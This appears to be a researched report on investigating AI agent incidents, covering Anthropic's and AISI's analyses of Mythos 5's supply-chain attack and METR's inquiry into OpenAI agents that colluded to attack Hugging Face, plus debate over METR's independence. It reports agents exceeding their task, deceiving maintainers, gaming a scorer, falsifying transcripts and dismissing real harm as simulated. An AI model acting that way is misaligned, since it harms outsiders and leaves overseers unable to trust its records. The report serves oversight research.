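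The timing of a warning also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic reminded it, immediately before an action, that only the named systems were in scope. It stopped in 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model keeps doing something partly because it has already been doing it.

Reruns also changed the assessment of the unreleased research model, which had seemed the best behaved of the three in July because it stopped after recognizing a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. But when Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its original target. The lack of such an option seems to have been an important part of the cause for this model.

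A rerun is itself a simulation, which weakens the method. A model that recognizes this may behave worse because nothing is at stake, or better because it suspects a test. In Anthropic's imitation of the capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the setting, or at least the people in it, as fake. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with OpenAI's model in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They thought its awareness of the simulation may have driven some of the behavior, but they were still concerned. Their concern seems justified, because in the summer's events Mythos 5 had wrongly believed its setting was fake and acted on that belief.

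### Comparing checkpoints

Reruns show what in the situation affects an agent. To find out where its habits came from, investigators have to look at training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and investigators can give each one the same test. If reinforcement learning taught the model a bad habit, the habit should become more common from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing checkpoints also helps to answer whether the behavior emerged suddenly, a question The Decoder reports METR has raised.

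Anthropic used this approach on the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown. It built 12 scenarios to elicit this reasoning, and another AI model graded the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 midway through reinforcement learning and about 4.1 once finished. Claude Opus 5 improved much more, from about 4.4 early in training to 1.7 near the end.

This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the rewards steadily taught Mythos 5 to fool itself. But the habit may still have come from an earlier stage of training, or a small group of tasks may have strengthened a severe form of it while the average fell. Comparisons between models are even weaker evidence, because a developer changes many things from one model to the next.

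### Searching the training data

Reinforcement learning produces too many episodes (attempts at a task) for anyone to read, so investigators search them with a classifier. But even an accurate classifier gives misleading results when the behavior they are looking for is rare.

Take a hypothetical search of 5 million episodes, of which 500 contain the behavior. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It correctly flags 475 episodes, but 1% of the remaining 4,999,500 is 49,995. Investigators can then run a second classifier with the same error rates over everything that the first one flagged:

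| Stage | Episodes with the behavior | Episodes without it | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 500 | 4,999,500 | n/a |
| After one pass | 475 | 49,995 | 0.9% |
| After two passes | 451 | 500 | 47% |

After one pass, more than 99% of the flags are wrong. Anyone who trusted them would report the behavior in about 1% of training, a hundred times the true rate. The second pass leaves about 950 episodes, few enough for people to read.

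The improvement depends on the two passes making independent mistakes. If the same model reads the same episode with nearly the same instructions, it will probably repeat its errors, and the second pass will remove far fewer false hits. Investigators can reduce this problem by using a different model for the second pass or by giving it different information, such as the actions without the reasoning. They also need to read a random sample of the episodes that the classifier did not flag to estimate how many it missed.

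The rarity in this example is realistic. Anthropic searched for training episodes in which Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its environment was simulated, and found that they made up about 0.025% of the total, or one in 4,000. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that used imitation websites and applications. Design flaws made some of these tasks impossible to solve, and the model responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one episode, it noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be misuse, but did so anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

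These episodes closely resemble the later incidents. Anthropic suggested that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the search does not establish that the episodes caused the incidents. On the tasks in question, the rate of such episodes fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but did much better on the test of biased reasoning. If exposure to such episodes were the main cause, one would expect Opus 5 to have done worse.

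A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out the relevant records. Anthropic's July search of its test runs missed the January incident for this reason. The company found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the second identified only the four known incidents as serious. Recovering known cases is a useful check on a classifier, but four cases are too few to measure its accuracy.

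### Ablation and retraining

An ablation tests cause more directly, by comparing the model with a version retrained without the suspected part.

Suppose the original model misbehaves in 12 of 200 test runs, or 6%, and the retrained model in 2 of 200, or 1%. The drop is 5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the drop would vary by chance across repeated tests, is the square root of (0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 200), or about 1.8 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 8.6 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

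That would be good evidence that the two versions differ on this test, but weaker evidence that the removed part was a root cause. A fall from 6% to 1% would count as making the misbehavior much rarer, but the lower end of the interval allows for a more modest effect. The behavior can also occur without the removed part, as it did in the two remaining cases.

More seriously, the interval describes only repeated runs of two particular models. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on identical data can behave somewhat differently. To rule out chance as the explanation, the developer would have to retrain several times with and without the suspected part of the training. It should also train another version with an equal amount of unrelated training removed, because less training of any kind might make a model less able or less persistent. If investigators try 20 ablations and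 report only the most impressive, that one may look convincing by luck.

The result of even a careful ablation would apply only to the conditions tested. A behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs would probably not appear in 200 runs. A negative result can also mislead, because if two parts of the training each teach the same habit, removing only one may change nothing.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 includes a rough real example, in which the company trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included early forms of tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and also penalized the model for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it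 much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Because the training differed in two ways, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

Later Anthropic went back to a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training and resumed training from there with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on the test of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. This is the strongest evidence about training in the assessment, but it concerns a remedy that was left out. The checkpoint already scored 5.2, so something earlier had produced the biased reasoning. Anthropic said it had found no definitive root cause.

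### Why Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published parallel analyses of the incident in AISI's tests. Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code past a maintainer. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was deceiving "personas". AISI wanted to know whether the model attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise, and whether it had good reason to think so.

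When a long-running agent's transcript becomes too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

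After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run, although the facts it had been given should have led it not to. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

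The researchers also compiled 15 kinds of argument that models used to justify themselves and that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used these more often than any other model. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have such a file too. All the invalid arguments they found pointed toward the maintainer being simulated. Random errors should have gone both ways, so this pattern is good evidence of bias. In many other attacks the models had not considered harm at all. Explicit reasoning about it appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

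Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs AISI conducted with Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarized the company's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. The dishonesty goes beyond what Anthropic had found in its own incidents in September.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if the teams had worked separately, because AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. AISI's results also fit Anthropic's September reruns, where evidence that the situation was real changed Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. One apparent difference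 is that a single plain statement stopped the PyPI upload, while AISI's 16 additions did not stop the attack on the maintainer. The position of the information may explain this, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had received and AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. Nobody has tested that explanation across the two incidents.

XenoSpectrum also reported a disagreement over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues never saw Claude Opus 5.5 attack in their reruns, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility of an alignment test, which they thought might explain part of the improvement. In its September assessment, Anthropic had credited changes in training for the progress of slightly older models. The distinction matters because a model that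 behaves well only when it suspects a test may not behave well in ordinary use. AISI excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the same reruns because it was too aware of the simulation for the results to be reliable.

The cause in training also remains unproven. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. That would explain why its actions differed from its answers. Testing this would require detailed information about the training, which they left outside the study's scope. Anthropic has that information, but its own search for the root cause of biased reasoning had been inconclusive.

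Whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing is also unresolved. The distinction between misalignment and mistake assumes that a model either realizes it is causing harm or does not. Mythos 5 could recognize the harm when asked, but argued it away or ignored it while working. AISI's researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and present it as a hypothesis that their evidence supports. When a company decides what belongs in its incident log, a model's sincere-sounding claim to have been confused is therefore not enough to classify a case as a mistake.

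## METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI, August 2026

On July 29, the day after publishing its proposal for independent investigations, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The three spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR published their report on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI published its own.

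The investigators made good progress on the agents' motives, one of the two central questions in METR's proposal. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded most work on the other question, how training and deployment had produced those motives.

### The scope

OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. It began on the day when, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator-level access to the company's package service, and it ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Within this period, they could address seven questions:

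- Which models took part, and had OpenAI used them for internal work or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
- Did separate instances collaborate significantly?
- Did ExploitGym, the test they were taking, contribute to the misbehavior?

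According to METR, the first six questions closely resemble ones in the July 28 proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which suited the company because a flawed test would account for some of the misbehavior, but the question was also sensible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the weakness the task specifies. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones that had been given an impossible task by mistake.

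The agreement left out three questions that were in the proposal: whether the misbehavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training and could be corrected. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

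### Three visits instead of one

The original plan was a single two-day visit. It began on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day, July 31. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or what was missing.

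On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a list of broader data that would let METR check for gaps. METR offered to publish without the data if it could describe the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying the data would take substantial extra time to assemble, but invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6.

During the second visit, METR and Redwood measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, then searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. A report published at that point would have relied on a minority of the evidence, selected by OpenAI, the company under investigation.

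OpenAI then invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The new transcripts were chosen by a simple search for any ExploitGym run between July 7 and 13 that had touched the main board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files from the period. The investigators repeated their test with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and linked another six to an agent in the set. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself because many had small gaps.

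The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. METR's July suggestion that a quick inquiry could give the public basic facts still seems right, but a quick inquiry can miss a great deal if it relies on data the company has picked. The check that exposed the problem took little effort, and outside investigators could use it in any incident that leaves two separate records.

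### AI analysts that sided with the agents

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, often many millions of tokens each, so the team handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model for free and raised the rate limit tenfold between the first and third visits, to 400 million tokens per minute. METR took no payment but estimated that it had used about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. That would be a considerable expense for investigators who had to pay for it themselves.

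The AI analysts were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to rely on much of the analysis without verifying it.

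Bias was a more serious problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description to a private Hugging Face repository. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents had approved the submission. METR did not catch an analyst lying, but said it could not rule this out.

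The number of agents that used the message board is fairly reliable, because a plain text search could find them. The number that joined the attack is less reliable, because it came from GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications. The weakest findings are those that a behavior was rare or absent, such as the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because a lenient or dishonest analyst would have reported the same thing.

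A model from another company might have been less sympathetic, but OpenAI would then have had to show its unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor's system. METR argued that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. That argument is convincing, and it means the reliability of AI analysts will limit any investigation of an incident this large.

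### What the agents wanted

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them made contact through the message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

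OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, but METR found that within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They did not simply submit these answers. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the scorer, the program that graded their work, to search their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Most of their joint effort therefore went into ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

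The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR believes OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

The evidence for this motive is good but imprecise. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and noted every reason they gave. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past transcripts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. When the analyst had to choose one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels carefully. The two categories also overlap, because an agent might want an old transcript in order to learn how the scorer had judged it. It is therefore safe to say that most agents cared about the scorer,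 but whether few cared about stealing solutions is less certain.

The agents already believed that someone would check how they reached each answer, and this belief led them into a larger and more deceptive project. A developer might reasonably respond to agents breaking in to steal answers by warning them about such checks, but the warning might not prevent this kind of behavior.

### What they knew, and how they worked together

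Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent did stay out of it after deciding that the activity was malicious. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data, and a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security). The agent that vetoed it had apparently also found the Hugging Face credentials. No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

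METR also answered the proposal's question about collusion, at least for this incident. Besides using what others had left behind, the agents assigned work to one another, recruited volunteers, and set up rules for pausing or vetoing actions on shared systems. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Several agents ran experiments likely to ruin their chances on their own task, because the results might help the rest. Recruiters pressed them to do so, usually choosing agents with little computing budget left.

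It is harder to judge how effective the coordination was. The agents sometimes ignored the rules, overwrote one another's work, or acted on bad predictions. During the period, they also never achieved their main aim, a general way to get past the scorer they imagined. Early on July 12, a large share of them, including every major coordinator of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR did not know why, and nobody can say how far the agents would otherwise have gone.

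### False entries in the transcripts

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, many wanted to tamper with them. At least 20% of the agents in the data expressed a clear interest in doing so, and earlier searches with looser criteria found about half. Some succeeded on a small scale. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7% of those evaluated, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done.

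All the false entries the investigators saw were small tests and easy to recognize. They found no agent that had used many false entries for a further goal, and none that had managed to rewrite older parts of its transcript by July 13. The true share is probably somewhat above 7%, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. More skillful falsification would also be harder to detect. METR thought it unlikely that much skillful falsification had gone unnoticed, because it would have expected to also see attempts of intermediate skill.

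The agents were trying to fool a program rather than people, but investigators rely on the same records. Future investigators can't assume that a transcript is accurate just because the developer has not altered it. Reassuringly, the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their chain of thought, so the investigators could often read about a false entry in the reasoning beside it.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but METR believed its transcripts were of the kind a scorer would have read. Neither organization has explained the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not raise the point there.

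### The investigation measured against the proposal

The table below compares the investigation with the questions and kinds of access in the July 28 proposal, as The Decoder reported them. The table also includes the question about a broader pattern, which METR said in August was in its earlier post.

| Item in the proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Met | METR identified two models and their approximate shares |
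| Under what conditions? | Met | METR described the instructions and the impossible tasks, although OpenAI withheld some figures |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly met | METR noted that OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test, but could not assess how well the safeguards worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Met | The investigators had raw chains of thought, read mostly by AI analysts |
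| Did the agents try to deceive people? | Partly met | Searches found a few weak cases and could have missed stronger ones |
| Did separate instances collude? | Met | METR documented extensive cooperation |
| Would they have done something worse? | Unmet | Outside the scope |
| Was this part of a broader pattern? | Unmet | Outside the scope |
| Did particular training runs strengthen the behavior? | Unmet | Outside the scope |
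| Did the behavior emerge suddenly? | Unmet | Outside the scope |
| Would the planned fixes address the root causes? | Unmet | Outside the scope |
| Access to all the models involved | Partly met | The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype |
| Complete transcripts | Partly met | Nearly complete for July 7 to 13, with a single transcript from before that |
| Interviews with staff | Met | The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
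| Classifiers run over training data | Unmet | The investigators searched only transcripts from the test |
| Ablations | Unmet | Outside the scope |

The investigators' access to the models was more limited than it looks. METR had wanted to run the models involved to reproduce the misbehavior, but the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis. They could not query the prototype that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had broken into two companies was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would have done worse.

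The investigators asked to interview researchers who were studying the incident, and asked them about the agents' behavior and the data. They did not examine why the staff on call in June had let the test continue, because OpenAI's response was out of scope.

### The causes that only OpenAI examined

OpenAI looked for causes in training, and its August 26 report covers much of what the agreement with METR had excluded. The company used AI to review the reasoning in millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

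OpenAI gave examples of how this could happen. In one training task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. In another, on May 12, an agent could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the package service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate training, in which it had taught models to work together through an official tool. The prototype was in training during the weeks this first message board existed.

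That is a plausible explanation for why agents in July recognized a message board so quickly and knew what to do with it. One OpenAI researcher told METR something similar, suggesting that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR could describe how the July board began, but it could not pursue this explanation because the experience that had probably prepared the agents fell outside the period it was investigating.

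OpenAI's evidence is also weaker than an ablation because it shows only that the behavior increased during training. The charts in its report cover single training runs that contributed to the prototype, and one chart shows only part of a run. Outside researchers would want to know how OpenAI chose those runs, how accurate its classifiers were and whether other runs showed the same trends. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's analysis of its own model for the most important question in METR's proposal, and METR neither led nor reviewed that analysis.

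OpenAI's evidence about the test conditions is stronger. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could work for longer. This evidence agrees with METR's finding that impossible tasks had pushed agents toward cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. The 22% figure may be lower because an agent can sometimes solve a task through a weakness other than the intended one.

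The end date also mattered because agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19, and by then had gained administrator-level control over part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed that some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra but with different late-stage training. They used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. No outsider has examined that model's role, which bears directly on whether the problem was broader than one unusually persistent prototype. METR also could not rule out that agents had learned to rewrite their old transcripts during those six days.

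OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence include stronger isolation, monitoring of chains of thought, changes to training and more centralized incident response. It reported encouraging early results, including that a second AI model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each of the runs OpenAI tested. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, and a better reviewer would not remove behavior the agents may have learned in training. METR had wanted investigators to check whether the new training removes it.

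Neither report contains an independent account of the company's decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and said it was reviewing its procedures separately. thezvi was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decision-making and safety culture, but was astonished by METR's findings. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR did not print them either, but reported that OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

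### What OpenAI could remove or change

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could give a general description of the work's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning in the public version of the report, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, though it was unsure about a few of them.

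When OpenAI removed something from the report, METR tried to agree with it on wording that would tell readers about the removal. The removals acknowledged in the text include details about how many agents OpenAI ran, how often the agents' computing environments reset, and how the company had trained and used the prototype. The redaction statement at the top of the report covers only the remaining removals, none of which METR considered important to its conclusions.

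This assurance covers only METR's conclusions, and METR drew none about root causes. Information about the prototype's training could be vital for finding a root cause, but removing it could hardly have affected the conclusions METR did draw. The assurance therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI withheld nothing important about the incident.

OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had said that the four companies covered in its spring report had no editorial control over it. In August, it did not say that it had been obliged to accept OpenAI's suggestions, but it wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. METR said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during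 drafting, editing and redaction, but did not specify which ones.

### The dispute over independence

Critics argued that no other industry would accept an investigation on these terms as independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, approved the questions, supplied the data and the analysts, and reviewed the text. It could also refuse to let METR back in after the next incident. They thought the company got credit for outside scrutiny without accepting the risks. Some thought METR should have publicly withdrawn once it was clear that the agents had begun coordinating before the period METR could study.

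The investigators wrote in the report that they stood by their substantive claims despite the pressure. They described OpenAI as very forthcoming, noting that it had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

The investigators have the better case on the facts of the attack. OpenAI at first chose to proceed without the fuller data they had asked for, but by the third visit it had supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts, and the additional data made the company look worse. According to the published findings, hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly joined an intrusion that looked criminal, and dozens falsified their own records. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's version, in which the agents were looking for solutions and their tampering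 never reached the logs that mattered.

The critics have a stronger case about scope. The agreement excluded OpenAI's training and its response to the early warnings from the start, so OpenAI had no need to delete anything awkward about them. The arrangement is an excellent precedent for investigating what agents did, but other companies that copy all of it will also be able to invite outsiders in while keeping the search for root causes to themselves.

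## The September 2026 dispute over relying on METR

In September the dispute shifted from the terms of one investigation to METR itself, which by then was almost the only outside investigator that was widely trusted. Four organizations had reported that summer that their agents had acted against outsiders. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate, AISI was discussing a review with it, and Anthropic had said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned one too. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company and named METR as an example.

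Objections followed quickly. On September 14, Kevin Bass (2026) wrote on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success and called for a congressional investigation. Two days later, in the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) said flatly that it was not. On September 18, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too closely tied to the top AI companies. She wrote that a race was under way to decide who would be "anointed" as outside evaluators.

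### Why companies turned to METR

Investigating an AI incident takes technical skill, access to confidential material and a reputation the public trusts. Few groups have all three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, acknowledges that few outside organizations can assess such models rigorously and securely. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that most of the expertise is inside the companies. Their employees have the skill and the access, but the public has little reason to trust what they say about their own employer. A university researcher may have the skill and the reputation but usually can't see an unreleased model or its transcripts.

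METR had acquired all three by the summer of 2026, and its lead tends to grow. A company that has already vetted METR's staff and security has less to negotiate next time, and each investigation gives METR experience that nobody else can get.

METR did not set out to fill this role. In the 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, Beth Barnes denied that METR was providing meaningful oversight and said its priority was to develop the science of evaluations. METR hoped to write test procedures that governments, companies or other outside groups could use. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits.

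Relying so heavily on one organization would be a problem even if METR were beyond reproach. No second team can check its reading of private transcripts, and if a serious mistake discredited it, companies would have no obvious replacement. METR's results are also hard to compare with those of other assessors because, as the Forum notes, assessors design their studies very differently when there are no technical standards.

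### Money and free credits

Whether METR deserves this much trust depends partly on what independence means. An evaluator can be independent in its finances, its personal relationships, its control over what it publishes, and its freedom to displease a company without losing access, and METR's record differs considerably across these four.

METR is strict about cash and refuses even donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, had owned shares in the company. She wrote that she would have sold them sooner, but OpenAI had allowed sales only intermittently, and that in September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

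The objection to free credits is harder to dismiss. Gyges argued that credits are worth cash, since tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, and that an organization accepting millions of dollars' worth is not independent. The August investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of credits, and METR disclosed that thieves who stole one of its access keys in March used about $600,000 worth in three weeks. Credits make METR dependent on the companies that provide them, because much of its research would be very expensive without them and a company can stop providing them. However, nobody at METR gets richer from the credits, and Gyges did not suspect METR of reselling them.

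AISI funds METR and has discussed having METR review AISI's own incident, a financial conflict that neither Bass nor Gyges mentioned. METR's own rules would hardly allow it to accept similar funding from an AI company.

### Do donors' Anthropic shares compromise METR?

Bass's charge concerns money that reaches METR indirectly. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic and put the stock into his foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, the stake's value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and it now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass argued that Good Ventures is the dominant funder of a network of AI safety organizations that includes METR. He concluded that METR cannot afford to let Anthropic fail and is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll".

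METR's list of supporters is limited evidence for this. It includes foundations such as Pew and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. However, the list also includes "many others" and gives no amounts.

Gyges found that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded that program. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges suspected that RAND and Coefficient Giving had tacitly understood that the $10 million would end up at METR, but admitted that this was impossible to prove. If the grant is part of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August, it makes up about 14% of the total.

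That link is real, but it is much less direct than Anthropic paying METR. Anthropic does not decide what Good Ventures gives, and the RAND money passed through two other organizations first. For the link to distort a report, METR's staff would have to expect that a critical finding would lower Anthropic's value, that the foundation would give less as a result, and that METR would lose funding. They would also have to care more about this than about their reputation for accuracy, which attracts their other donors.

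Bass's account is also difficult to test. Bass claims that METR benefits both when Anthropic prospers and when the public becomes more afraid of AI. A report that Claude is dangerous would seem to serve the second interest and harm the first. Bass answers that fear also helps Anthropic, by creating hype for its models and support for regulation that would favor it. If so, a reassuring report and an alarming one would both count as evidence of bias.

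The evidence supports a smaller complaint, that outsiders cannot tell how much of METR's income comes from people who own Anthropic stock. METR could largely answer it by publishing the amount of each major grant, and the original source if METR knows it.

### Colleagues, friends and spouses

The personal ties are better documented. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who founded the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Critics had also singled out individuals at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger.

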